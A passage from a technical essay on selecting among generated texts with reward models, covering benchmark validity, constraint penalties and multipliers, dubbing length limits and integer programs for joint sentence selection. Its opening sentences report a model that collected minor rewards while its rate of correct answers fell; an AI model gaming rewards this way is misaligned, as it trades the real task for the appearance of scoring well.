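With lexicographic order, the second reward almost never counts, because detailed scores rarely tie. Rounding accuracy to the nearest tenth would produce more ties. A threshold suits cases where one quality is indispensable, as accuracy is in a contract. *What Broke & Why* reports that when rewards were simply added together, a model collected minor rewards while its rate of correct answers fell. Of the four methods compared, the only one that worked was withholding the minor rewards from incorrect answers.

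Adding more rewards does not necessarily give a better balance between qualities. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation*, Jung, Rho and colleagues (2026) selected generated videos using one reward for matching the text prompt and another for synchronised sound. With one video model, this improved text measures by 21% and audio-video measures by 28%. Adding two more rewards that also involved sound changed the gains to 14% and 30%. The extra rewards largely counted the same quality again. Some of the measures were also used as rewards for selection, so the gains are probably overstated. Averaging several reward models that score the same quality has a different purpose, which is to reduce the influence of any one model's errors.

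### Accuracy at the top of the pool

Benchmarks often report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better text gets the higher score. This can be a poor guide to selection. Suppose a reward model ranks the worst of 16 candidates first and the other 15 in the right order. It ranks 105 of the 120 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 87.5%, but selects the worst candidate. A model that ranks the best candidate first and orders the rest at random selects the best candidate, even though it ranks about 56% of pairs correctly on average.

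Joint selection requires scores that rank the top few versions of a sentence correctly and measure how much quality would be lost with each swap, because the term rule may exclude the top version.

Landesberg's results show that a judge's overall correlation with reference labels can overstate how well it chooses among responses to the same prompt. On 5,000 chatbot prompts with four responses each, GPT-5's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the labels, but a correlation of only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Selecting by these scores achieved 21% of the possible gain over random choice. The overall correlation was higher because some prompts had better responses than others, a difference that doesn't help in choosing among responses to one prompt. Recalibration that preserved the order of five judges' scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average and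 left the gain from selection almost unchanged.

The choice of judge made a large difference. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 achieved 69% of the possible gain and Llama-3.3-70B achieved 19%. The candidates mattered too. Including a deliberately bad response raised GPT-5's figure from 21% to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the good responses. In a pilot with only 24 prompts, where all candidates came from one model as in ordinary reranking, selection achieved 2% of the possible gain.

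*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence that benchmarks can predict best-of-n results. Most of the benchmark requires a reward model to pick the one right response out of four. In a further experiment, 113 reward models each selected from 16 responses per prompt on seven other tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. Benchmark scores correlated with average best-of-16 performance at 0.87. The correlation was weaker for some individual tests, and one language model wrote all the responses.

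A correlation across 113 models of very different quality is also of little help in choosing among the top five. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues likewise found that their new benchmark poorly predicted results in reinforcement learning, since reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 performed similarly well.

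Reward models can also do much worse on a different kind of choice. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four responses to each task in different styles, then worded the prompt so that only one style fitted. The best of 24 reward models ranked 70% of pairs correctly, but the highest rate of picking the right response out of four was 49%, against 25% for guessing. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which scored 78.4 on RewardBench 2, managed 49% on this four-way choice. A developer translating contracts would learn more from a few hundred human judgements of their own system's candidate translations than from either benchmark.

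RewardBench 2 also tests reward models on exact instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". The leading model scored 84.1 overall, but on these instructions it picked the one compliant response only 66.3% of the time. Malik and colleagues used short programs to check which responses complied. A reranking system can check a word limit the same way, instead of relying on the reward model to detect violations.

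## Stating and enforcing hard constraints

A program can check a word limit by counting, but an automatic system has to use a learned model to judge whether a text is dangerous. Rules also differ in whether they apply to a single sentence or to the whole document.

| | One sentence | Whole document |
|---|---|---|
| A program can check it | At most 40 words; every figure in the source also appears in the translation; valid format | At most 400 words; one term for *Mieter* throughout |
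| A learned model estimates it | The sentence contains no insult | The assembled text doesn't explain how to do something dangerous |

A program gives the same answer every time, but it checks the rule exactly as written. If the rule requires "tenant" in the translation of every German sentence that contains the letters *Mieter*, the program will reject a translation that correctly renders *Mieterhöhung* as "rent increase". The word limit also needs a definition of "word", because "move-in" could count as one or two.

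With a learned model, the developer has to choose the score at which a text fails. That requires a scale with a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone do not provide. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, therefore trained their *cost model*, which scores how harmful a text is, on responses that people labelled safe or unsafe, though it can still misjudge a text.

Document rules are harder to enforce because the choice of one sentence affects which others are allowed, but some of them can become sentence rules. If the company decides on "tenant" before selection starts, the program only has to look for that word in each sentence. Dividing the 400-word limit into 20 words per sentence also works, but it would reject a clause that needs 30 words even if its neighbours needed only 10.

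### Filters, penalties and prices

The simplest way to enforce a rule is to filter out the candidates that break it before picking the highest-scoring one. However, a filter treats a sentence one word over the limit the same as one 50 words over.

The alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to the size of the violation times a number λ, called the *multiplier*. At λ = 0.02 per word, a candidate three words over the limit loses 0.06 points.

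Some systems charge only for the excess over the limit, and others charge for the whole quantity, here every word. The choice matters. Here are three invented candidates for a sentence with a limit of 25 words:

| Candidate | Words | Reward | After charging 0.02 per excess word | After charging 0.02 per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| B | 25 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| C | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

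A filter selects B. Penalizing excess words also selects B at this penalty, but at 0.01 per word A would score highest, at 0.85. Penalizing every word selects C, which is shorter than it needs to be and worse than B.

A large enough penalty on the excess is as strict as a filter. Pandit and colleagues prove a version of this for best-of-n. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and R, and the penalty per unit of excess, λ, is at least R/ε. Any candidate that exceeds the limit by more than ε then scores below zero, while any candidate within the limit scores at least zero. So if the pool contains a candidate within the limit, the winner exceeds the limit by at most ε. The paper also allows rewards down to −R, for which λ would have to be twice as high. Word counts are whole numbers, so with rewards between 0 and 1, any penalty above 1 per excess word rules out A and every other candidate over the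 limit.

The two methods still differ when every candidate violates the constraint. The filter then returns nothing, while the penalty at this weight returns the candidate that exceeds the limit by the least.

Pandit and colleagues tried their penalty on 80 prompts, with 10 responses to each. A human expert judged 76 of the selected responses safe, and 73 both safe and helpful. For responses from a language model trained with an older method, the figures were 49 and 44. The two language models differed, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the penalty. The proof concerns the cost model's scores rather than actual harm, so it does not rule out unsafe responses like the four selected here.

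A very large penalty weight can reduce helpfulness when the violation is a learned score. Pandit and colleagues trained a language model using the penalty with a weight of 30, which brought all its responses within the safety limit but made many of them much less helpful.

### Length matching in dubbing

Automatic dubbing shows how far a penalty can be from a guarantee. A dubbed line has to fit the time in which the original actor speaks, so researchers have tried to keep each translation within 10% of the source's length in characters. Lakew, Virkar and colleagues (2021), in *Isometric MT*, describe a score from earlier work for reranking translations:

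score = (1 − α) log P + α / (1 + |length of translation − length of source|)

P is the probability the translation model assigns to the candidate, and α is a weight between 0 and 1 that developers tune on sample data.

If the source line has 50 characters, a translation may have between 45 and 55. The length term is 1 for a translation of exactly 50 characters, 0.5 for 51, 0.167 for 55 and 0.143 for 56. It falls far more at the first character of difference than at the one that breaks the rule. With α = 0.5, a 56-character translation scores higher than a 55-character one if its probability is 2.5% higher.

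The reranker that Lakew and colleagues tested chose among 50 candidates per line, using a modified length term that was based on the ratio of source and translation lengths and always favoured the shorter translation. It kept 90.0% of lines within the 10% band for Italian, 91.5% for French, 93.1% for German and 95.5% for Spanish, compared with 30% to 57% for ordinary translation. Up to one line in ten still fell outside the band. A filter would have returned a line within the band whenever the pool contained one.

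### Finding the price by calibration

It is hard to guess a good value of λ, especially when the violation is a harmfulness score in arbitrary units. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate it from a limit that the developer states. Their method, LARA, uses a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harmfulness. Lower costs are safer, and costs can be negative. The developer sets a limit τ on the average cost, and LARA looks for the λ at which selecting by r − λc just meets that limit:

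1. Sample 20 responses to each of 2,000 calibration prompts, and score every response with both models.
2. Try a value of λ. For each prompt, weight every response in proportion to exp((r − λc)/β). This imitates a selection that favours high net scores, and a smaller β makes it favour them more strongly.
3. Calculate the weighted average cost over all the prompts. If it is above τ, raise λ, and if it is below τ, lower λ. Binary search, which halves the range of possible values each time, soon finds the right one.
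4. Repeat the search on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration prompts and use the 97.5th percentile of the results, in case the prompts are unrepresentative. This takes about two minutes.
5. For each new prompt, sample 20 responses and return the one with the highest r − λc.

Binary search works because raising λ shifts weight towards responses with lower costs, so the average cost never rises. It falls at a rate equal to the variance of the costs within a prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. If all the responses to a prompt are equally harmful, no value of λ can make the selection for that prompt safer.

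For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, β is 1 and the limit on average cost is 0. One response has reward 2 and cost 1, and the other has reward 1 and cost −1. At λ = 0, the first response gets 73% of the weight and the average cost is 0.46, which is too high. At λ = 1, it gets 27% and the average is −0.46, which is lower than necessary. At λ = 0.5, both responses have a net score of 1.5, so they get equal weight and the average cost is exactly 0. LARA's search would choose this λ, although half of the weight is still on a response with a cost of 1.

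LARA bounds the average cost, so individual outputs can still break the limit. An average suits a shared budget, such as the cost of printing a thousand contracts. It doesn't suit a word limit on each contract, because a client whose contract has 430 words isn't helped by other contracts having only 370. For harmful content, an average can be worse than useless, because many very safe responses can offset a rare, severe failure.

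Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate human labels for helpfulness and harm. With the language model Llama-3.2-3B and 20 candidates per prompt, they obtained these results:

| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
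| −5.00 | none | infeasible |

The average met every limit except the last. This evidence matters more than the theory, which covers the weighted selection in step 2 and only approximates a strict best-of-20. The table also shows why the paper calls λ a "shadow price", the economist's term for how much reward is lost by tightening a limit by one unit. A limit of −3 doesn't reduce the reward, because ordinary best-of-20 already meets it. Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.5 multiplies λ by ten, since few pools contain a much safer text.

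Chittepu and colleagues then used other models to evaluate responses to 1,024 test prompts. In scores from a separate pair of reward and cost models, selecting with λ = 0.6 gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods that leave the language model unchanged. Raising λ to 2.0 reduced helpfulness and added little safety. Safe RLHF, which retrains the language model under a similar limit, did better than all of these methods.

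When GPT-4o-mini rated the same responses, its scores barely changed with λ. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, which suggests it was mostly rating overall quality. That is plausible, but the effect may also have been too small to detect. The limit of −4 lowered the average cost by only 0.6 compared with no penalty, and the paper reports no human ratings that could help distinguish between the two explanations.

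Multipliers also help to solve joint selection problems, and there a program can check the finished document against the limit itself.

### Constraining generation

Filters and penalties act on finished candidates, but a system can also prevent some violations while the model is writing. *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, FALCON, which uses a language model to solve planning problems such as routing delivery vehicles. Before the model samples each token, a program works out which tokens could continue a correctly formatted answer and sets the probability of all others to zero. The finished answer therefore always has matching brackets and mentions only stops that exist.

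This technique works well for text in a fixed data format, but it does not guarantee that the content is right. FALCON's model can still write a correctly formatted route that overloads a vehicle. Rules about prose are harder to enforce this way. A program can stop the model after 25 words, but that may leave a sentence unfinished. If the program bans "lessee", the model may write "renter" instead of "tenant".

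Developers can also include the rule in the model's input. In the dubbing experiments, a label before the source sentence specified the target length of the translation. The label alone raised the share of lines within the 10% band from 30–57% to 73–88%. Including the rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, but more candidates will pass a filter.

### When no candidate passes

Suppose each candidate passes the filter with probability p, independently of the others. All n candidates for a sentence then fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that each of the m sentences in a document has at least one passing candidate is:

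(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)ᵐ

If each candidate passes with probability p = 0.3, all eight candidates for a sentence fail 5.8% of the time. The chance that every one of the rental contract's 20 sentences has at least one passing candidate is then only about 30%. Sampling 16 candidates per sentence raises that chance to 94%, and sampling 22 raises it to 99%.

These figures hold only if every sentence is equally difficult. If 18 of the 20 sentences have a pass rate of 0.33 and the other two, perhaps long legal definitions, have a rate of 0.02, the average is still about 0.3. But with 16 candidates per sentence, the chance that every sentence has at least one passing candidate falls from 94% to 7%.

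The FALCON experiments also show that extra samples do little for the hardest problems. One comparison system had to find large groups of points in a network with no two points connected. A single attempt gave a valid answer for 83% of the problems, but eight attempts still left 6% without one. If all the problems had been equally hard, all eight attempts would have failed less than once in a million times. A system therefore needs a plan for when none of its samples are valid.

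When some sentences fail a constraint, the system can start by resampling only those sentences. If each attempt passes with probability p, the first passing candidate takes 1/p attempts on average, which is about 3 when p is 0.3 and 50 when p is 0.02, so the number of attempts needs a cap. Changing the prompt can help more than repeating it, for example by telling the model that its earlier versions were six words too long.

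Another option is to repair a failed candidate. FALCON has a repair program for each type of problem. If a route overloads a vehicle, the program splits the route in two, and if a route visits a stop twice, the program deletes the duplicate. With repair, every answer was valid on all seven types of problem, even with a single attempt. Without it, 94% of answers were valid when the task was to find the shortest round trip, and 85% when it was to route vehicles with limited capacity. Simple problems needed repair in about 3% of cases, and complex ones in up to 18.5%.

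Liu and colleagues also prove that repair reduces quality at most in proportion to the size of the violation, if small changes to an answer have small effects on its quality. That assumption is reasonable for delivery routes but often false for prose. For example, deleting "not" from a contract clause to save a word reverses its meaning. Replacing "lessee" with "tenant" is a fairly safe repair, but cutting a sentence to length usually requires a model to rewrite it, and the system then has to check and score the result like any other candidate.

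If neither works, the developer can relax the rules. *Constraint-Bound Agnostic Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which concerns searching for good designs when each test is expensive, does this by taking the candidate with the smallest total violation. Adding up violations requires a common scale, and it is hard to say how many excess words are as bad as one wrong term. It is easier to decide in advance the order in which to relax the rules. For the contract, the company might allow 410 words first, then 420, and only then a second term for *Mieter*. A rule against dangerous content would never be relaxed. The system should also report which rule it relaxed, since the client would otherwise assume that the translation meets all of them.

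The last resort is to return no text. *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (2025) gives an algorithm that looks for the best of K options and returns the extra label K + 1 if it eliminates all of them. A separate label prevents the rest of the system from mistaking a failure for an answer. A translation system can abstain on one sentence out of 20 and send only that sentence to a human translator.

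### Whether the rule is right

When pools are often empty, the rule itself may be at fault. The 10% band in dubbing research is an example. *Dubbing in Practice* (Brannon, Virkar and Thompson, 2022) compared English dialogue from Amazon's television shows with the professional Spanish and German dubs, using lines spoken while the actor's mouth was visible, where timing should matter most. Among lines with at least 50 characters in English, nearly 60% of the dubs differed in length by more than 10%. When shorter lines were included, the figure was at least 69% in each language. A strict filter would therefore have rejected most of the professionals' work, with a pass rate of about 0.3, as in the example above.

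The lines that broke the rule were also more often too long in German and too short in Spanish. In German, 53% of the lines were at least 10% longer than the English and 16% were at least 10% shorter. In Spanish, 30% were at least 10% longer and 42% were at least 10% shorter.

One reason is that character count is only a rough measure of timing. The ratio of the two texts' lengths had a correlation of 0.62 with the ratio of their spoken durations, but only 0.28 with how much the original and dubbed speech overlapped in time. Dubbers did not follow the timing strictly either. For a typical line, both actors were speaking for 73% of the time that at least one of them was. Brannon and colleagues conclude that dubbers would rather break the timing than vary their speaking rate.

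This doesn't prove that automatic systems can ignore length. Synthetic voices may be less able than actors to change pace without sounding unnatural, which is one argument for the 10% rule. The study also recorded what dubbers do, not what viewers like. The human evaluation in *Isometric MT* can't settle the question, because its final score gave no credit to translations outside the band, however good they were.

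A dubbing system could instead generate the speech for each candidate, measure how long it lasts and reject any that runs longer than the scene allows. A long translation would then pass if the voice can speak it quickly enough. Similarly, if the rental contract has a 400-word limit because the translation has to fit on one page, the program should lay out the page and check whether the text fits.

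## Selecting jointly across sentences

A joint selection problem is usually stated as an *integer program*, which general-purpose software can solve. An integer program has whole-number variables, a score to maximise, and a list of limits. The score and the limits must be *linear*, which means that each is calculated by multiplying every variable by a fixed number and adding the results.

### The integer program

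Each candidate gets a variable xᵢ(k), which is 1 if the system chooses candidate k for sentence i and 0 if it doesn't. Write rᵢ(k) for the candidate's reward, wᵢ(k) for its number of words, and L for the word limit. The program is:

maximise Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢ(k) xᵢ(k)

subject to:

- Σₖ xᵢ(k) = 1 for every sentence i
- Σᵢ Σₖ wᵢ(k) xᵢ(k) ≤ L
- every xᵢ(k) is 0 or 1

Here Σₖ sums over the candidates in one pool, and Σᵢ sums over the sentences. The first constraint makes the system choose exactly one candidate from each pool, and the second keeps the document within the word limit. For the rental contract, the program covers all 1.2 × 10²⁴ combinations with only 320 variables, 20 equations and one inequality.

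Srikumar and Roth (2023), in *The Integer Linear Programming Inference Cookbook*, point out that a solver is the wrong tool when "exactly one" is the only constraint, because scanning for the highest score finds the answer. An integer program becomes useful when another constraint links the pools.

If the constraint is a single shared budget, the program is a *multiple-choice knapsack problem*. *Multiple-Choice Knapsack with Small Items* (Pawlewicz, 2026) defines this as choosing exactly one item from each class to maximize the total price while keeping the total weight within a capacity. Here the classes are candidate pools, the prices are rewards and the weights are word counts.

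The problem is hard in theory even with two candidates per sentence, meaning that no known method solves every large instance quickly. *Towards Optimizing the Costs of LLM Usage* (2024) proves this hardness for a similar problem, in which a system sends each section of a document to one of two language models under a cost budget. But a limit of a few hundred words is small enough for exact methods.

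### Three sentences and 60 words

Here are three sentences with three candidates each and invented rewards. The limit is 60 words.

| Candidate | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9 points, 30 words | 8 points, 28 words | 6 points, 25 words |
| b | 7 points, 20 words | 7 points, 18 words | 5 points, 15 words |
| c | 4 points, 12 words | 3 points, 10 words | 4 points, 10 words |

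Choosing the best candidate for each sentence separately gives a, a, a, with 23 points and 83 words, which is 23 words too many.

There are only 27 combinations, so we can find the best allowed one by hand. For each of the nine ways to choose sentences 1 and 2, we work out how many words remain and take the best version of sentence 3 that fits. The last column also requires consistent terms. Suppose candidates 1a, 1c and 3a use "tenant", candidates 1b, 3b and 3c use "lessee", and sentence 2 uses neither. Sentences 1 and 3 must then use the same word.

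| Sentences 1 and 2 | Words left for sentence 3 | Best total under the word limit | Best total with the term rule as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | 2 | none | none |
| a, b | 12 | **20** (3c, 58 words) | none |
| a, c | 20 | 17 (3b, 55 words) | none |
| b, a | 12 | 19 (3c, 58 words) | **19** (3c, 58 words) |
| b, b | 22 | 19 (3b, 53 words) | **19** (3b, 53 words) |
| b, c | 30 | 16 (3a, 55 words) | 15 (3b, 45 words) |
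| c, a | 20 | 17 (3b, 55 words) | none |
| c, b | 30 | 17 (3a, 55 words) | 17 (3a, 55 words) |
| c, c | 38 | 13 (3a, 47 words) | 13 (3a, 47 words) |

Under the word limit alone, the best set is a, b, c, with 20 points and 58 words. The shortest version of sentence 3 makes room for the strongest version of sentence 1. But this set uses "tenant" in sentence 1 and "lessee" in sentence 3. With the term rule, the best score falls to 19, which b, b, b and b, a, c both reach. A solver may return either set. If the company prefers the shorter text, it can subtract a tiny amount of reward per word to break the tie.

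The term rule also makes candidate 1a unusable, although it has the highest reward of the nine. Choosing 1a forces 3a, and together they use 55 words. That leaves five words for sentence 2, whose shortest version has ten. A system that chose sentences from left to right and started with 1a could not stay within the word limit.

How much a rule lowers the best score depends on the other rules. Without a word limit, the term rule would not lower it at all, because the best selection, a, a, a, already uses "tenant" in both places. With a limit of 73 words, the best selection is a, b, a, which scores 22 with or without the term rule. At 63 words, the best score is 21 without the rule and 20 with it. A company that wants to know how much its glossary lowers the score therefore has to measure the difference at the length limit it will use.

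### Kinds of coupling

Many rules that tie sentences together have a simple linear form:

| Coupling | Example | Linear form |
|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | At most 400 words in total | The word counts of the chosen candidates add up to at most 400 |
| Agreement | One term for *Mieter* throughout | In every sentence that mentions the *Mieter*, the variables of the "tenant" candidates add up to t, where t is 0 or 1 for the whole document |
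| Exclusion | Candidate 2 of sentence 4 and candidate 7 of sentence 5 repeat the same phrase | x₄(2) + x₅(7) ≤ 1 |
| Dependency | Candidate 3 of sentence 9 uses an abbreviation that an earlier sentence must define | x₉(3) is at most the sum of the variables of earlier candidates that define it |

In the three-sentence example, we can write the term rule as the single equation x₁(a) + x₁(c) = x₃(a) or as five inequalities that each forbid one mismatched pair. Both versions allow the same texts, but Srikumar and Roth warn that unnecessarily long encodings can slow a solver down.

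Some more unusual rules can also be written as inequalities. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tests language models on rules such as giving every sentence a different last word, or making each sentence longer than the one before. The first rule needs one inequality per word, so that at most one chosen candidate ends with it. The second needs one inequality per pair of neighbouring sentences, so that the later sentence has more words.

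Preferences about how sentences fit together go into the score, which takes an extra step. Suppose a model rates how well candidate k of sentence 4 leads into candidate l of sentence 5. The program should count this rating only if it chooses both candidates, which means multiplying x₄(k) by x₅(l), and a product of variables isn't linear. The remedy is an extra variable y for the pair, with three linking inequalities:

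- y ≤ x₄(k)
- y ≤ x₅(l)
- y ≥ x₄(k) + x₅(l) − 1

The program adds the pair's rating times y to the total. If either candidate is missing, one of the first two inequalities makes y 0, which prevents a bonus for a pair that isn't in the text. If both are present, the third makes y 1, which ensures that a bad pair incurs its penalty.

In the three-sentence example, we could replace the term rule with a penalty for mixing terms. With a penalty of half a point, a, b, c still wins with 19.5. With a penalty of two points, its score drops to 18, and the consistent sets win with 19. The switch comes at exactly one point, which is how much the rule lowers the best total score.

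Pair scores make the program much larger. The contract's 19 joins have 256 pairs each, or 4,864 in all. Scoring every pair of sentences, however far apart, would take 48,640 ratings. Pair scores also miss some faults that appear only over longer runs of sentences. Two consecutive sentences that begin with "The tenant shall" are normal in a contract, but six in a row are tedious.

A reward model that scores the assembled document would detect the repetition, but its score does not fit this form because it is one number for the whole text, with no fixed amount for each candidate or pair. Srikumar and Roth note that any problem with discrete choices has a linear objective in principle. We could, for instance, give every complete document its own variable. That takes 27 variables for the three-sentence example and 1.2 × 10²⁴ for the contract, and the reward model would have to score every document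 first. A practical system can approximate the document score with sentence and pair scores, or use the integer program to produce a shortlist of allowed documents for the reward model to score.

### Reluctant paraphrase

Mark Dras described most of this in 1997 in *Reluctant Paraphrase*. He starts from a text that its author considers perfect but has to change, perhaps because it is one page over a conference's limit. Every change to such a text does some harm, so the aim is to meet the imposed limits with as little harm as possible.

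A program generates paraphrases of individual sentences, and each paraphrase has a 0/1 variable and a cost. Dras suggests basing the cost on lost meaning, as when "a girl standing in the corner" becomes "a girl in the corner", and on changes in what the sentence presents as new information. The integer program minimises the total cost and allows at most one paraphrase per sentence. This is equivalent to choosing exactly one version of each sentence, because the original can serve as an option with no weight and no price. Pawlewicz explains that, for knapsack problems in general, such an option can be added to every class.

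The paper's example has three sentences and 33 words. The first sentence is "The cat sat on the mat which was by the door." In the second, the cat eats cream that its owner has ladled out. The third is "The owner, an eminent engineer, had a convertible used in a bank robbery." There are four possible paraphrases:

| Paraphrase | Words | Function words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop "which was" from sentence 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
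| Split sentence 2 in two | +3 | +3 | +1 |
| Split sentence 3 in two | +3 | +3 | +1 |
| Drop "an eminent engineer" from sentence 3 | −3 | −1 | 0 |

Dras sets three limits. The text must not get longer, the average sentence may have at most 10 words, and function words (grammatical words such as "the", "which" and "by") must make up at least 52.5% of the text. The last limit keeps the other two from compressing the text too far, because a text with too few function words is dense and hard to read. The original fails the last two limits, with an average of 11 words per sentence and 17 function words out of 33, or 51.5%.

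An average is a ratio, which isn't linear, but multiplying out fixes that. The limit on average length is:

(33 + change in words) / (3 + change in sentences) ≤ 10

This is the same as:

change in words − 10 × change in sentences ≤ −3

Dropping "an eminent engineer" contributes −3 to the left side, which is just enough. Splitting a sentence contributes 3 − 10 = −7, but it adds three words, so on its own it breaks the limit on total length. Dras treats the share of function words the same way.

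The four paraphrases allow 12 combinations, since sentence 3 can take only one of its two. Dropping "an eminent engineer" alone meets all the limits, giving 30 words, 10 words per sentence on average and 53.3% function words. Also dropping "which was" lowers function words to 50%, which is too low, but splitting sentence 2 as well raises them to 54.8%. Dras lists two solutions, the first change alone and all three together. By the paper's figures, dropping "an eminent engineer" and splitting sentence 2 also meets the limits. This third solution doesn't affect the answer, because every change has a positive penalty and all three solutions drop that phrase. Dropping it alone therefore has the lowest total penalty, whatever the individual penalties are.

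Dras also tried the method on a magazine article from *The Atlantic Monthly*, with 72 sentences, 1,791 words and 84 possible paraphrases. With no limits set, using every paraphrase that helped could cut the article's length by at most about 15%, or its average sentence length by about 30%. He ran the full optimisation on only the first 19 sentences, with rough numerical penalties, and the paper doesn't report what readers thought of the result.

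If we keep the limits but replace the hand-written paraphrases with sampled candidates and the costs with rewards from a learned model, we get the program for the rental contract.

### Summaries and generated descriptions

In the 2000s, researchers applied integer programming to many language tasks. Srikumar and Roth list information extraction, machine translation and summarisation among them. The *Proceedings of the Workshop on Integer Linear Programming for Natural Language Processing* (2009) explain that the method appealed to researchers because they could concentrate on describing the problem, add rules about the whole text, and leave the search to existing solvers. The summarisation systems came close to joint selection but usually copied sentences from the source, so they decided which sentences to include instead of which version of each to use.

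McDonald, in *A Study of Global Inference Algorithms in Multi-Document Summarization* (2007), compared an exact integer program with two methods that need less computation. The program scores a summary by the total relevance of its sentences, minus a penalty for each pair that repeats the same information, and limits the summary's length. *Utilização de Grafos e Matriz de Similaridade na Sumarização Automática de Documentos* (2016) gives the full program, with the same three linking inequalities as above. McDonald proved that the general problem is hard, but a method based on the knapsack problem came close to the exact solution.

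Other work scored the content of a summary more directly. *Multi-Document Summarization by Maximizing Informative Content-Words* (2007) scored each word by its frequency and position, then looked for the set of sentences with the highest total score within a length limit. Clarke and Lapata (2008), in *Global Inference for Sentence Compression*, used integer programming to shorten individual sentences while obeying linguistic rules.

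The result most relevant to reranking comes from a system that offered the solver several versions of the same sentence. *The ICSI Summarization System at TAC 2008* (Gillick, Favre and Hakkani-Tür, 2008) describes two systems entered in a summarisation competition. The first copied whole sentences and did at least as well as any other entry on the main task. The second could also use shortened versions. It scored high on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with human summaries, but human assessors gave it lower scores, perhaps partly because ROUGE doesn't measure grammar.

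*Producing Compact Texts with Integer Linear Programming in Concept-to-Text Generation* (Lampouras and Androutsopoulos, 2018) applies joint selection to texts generated from databases. Older systems first choose which facts to include, then how to word each one, and finally which sentences to merge. The most important facts, chosen first, may need many words, when slightly less important ones might have fit into a single sentence. The paper's integer program makes all three decisions together to include as many facts per word as possible. On databases of wines, consumer electronics and diseases, it produced more compact texts than the step-by-step systems, and their perceived quality was no worse.

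### Joint selection with modern models

Few, if any, published systems from 2025 or 2026 sample several versions of every sentence, score them with a model of human preference, and use exact joint optimization to choose one version of each sentence. Most published systems select one unit at a time, though companies may use joint selection privately.

Dubbing is a good example because researchers routinely generate several versions of each line. *Length Aware Speech Translation for Video Dubbing* (2025) generates translations of different lengths, estimates how long each would take to speak, and picks the one closest in duration to the original, subject to some quality rules. *Fine-grained Video Dubbing Duration Alignment with Segment Supervised Preference Optimization* (2025) builds training data by working through a dialogue in order. For each line, it samples several translations with the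 earlier choices in the prompt, discards the worst 20% by quality estimation, and selects by duration. Later lines can't change earlier choices. This is reasonable for timing alone, because each line has its own slot in the film and saving a second in one doesn't help another. But a rule about terms or forms of address would still make the choices for different lines depend on each other.

The same mathematics is more often used to allocate computation. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) treats dividing a limited number of tokens among several problems as a multiple-choice knapsack, in which the model has to guess token use in advance. In *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers*, Glavas, Chataoui and colleagues (2024) used a knapsack to decide how many layers of a 24-layer language model to run for each prompt. An average of 5.6 layers matched the quality of the full model, but this assumed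 perfect knowledge of how well each option would score, which a real system would have to predict.

Integer programs are also still useful for keeping a language model's decisions consistent. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) prompts a language model for its confidence in each possible label, then finds the combination of labels with the highest total confidence that obeys a set of if-then rules. Unlike the dubbing systems, it makes an exact joint choice, but it chooses labels instead of sentences.

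The published system most similar to the contract system may be the summariser in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026). It generated 12 summaries of each source, split them into sentences, and built a new summary of at most three sentences from the combined pool. One measure scored how well each sentence covered the source, and a learned model called MiniCheck scored whether the source supported it. An integer program chose the sentences to maximise the sum of these scores, minus a penalty for each pair of similar sentences. It didn't have to include a version of every sentence, and it didn't use a model of human preference.

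The paper also tested a greedy method, which adds one sentence at a time, on the same pools and scores. On sets of related news articles, with the summarisation model PRIMERA, the results were as follows:

| Method | MiniCheck | AlignScore | Word overlap with human summary (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 63.1 | 53.3 | 41.1 |
| Greedy selection | 83.9 | 69.9 | 38.9 |
| Integer program | 85.4 | 71.3 | 37.3 |

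AlignScore, another measure of factual support, was not used for selection. Greedy selection achieved more than 90% of the integer program's gain on both measures of support. The advantage over ordinary summaries is harder to interpret, because those had no three-sentence limit and shorter texts contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

An exact solver might matter more for the contract than for a summary. A greedy summariser can always leave out a sentence that doesn't fit, but a translation needs a version of every sentence, so an early choice can leave no valid options for the rest, as choosing candidate 1a did.

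Neither method scored how well one sentence led into the next. The sentences in each summary followed the order of the source, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that sentences from different drafts can clash in style or join abruptly. Annotators compared 100 pairs of summaries, using a third selection method from the paper, and preferred the assembled summary 61 times and the ordinary one 26 times. Coherence was the only quality on which the ordinary summaries scored higher, by 4.42 to 4.36 out of 5. That loss is small, but it could be larger in the rental contract, which has 19 joins between sentences, compared with two in a three-sentence summary.

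## Algorithms that make joint selection tractable

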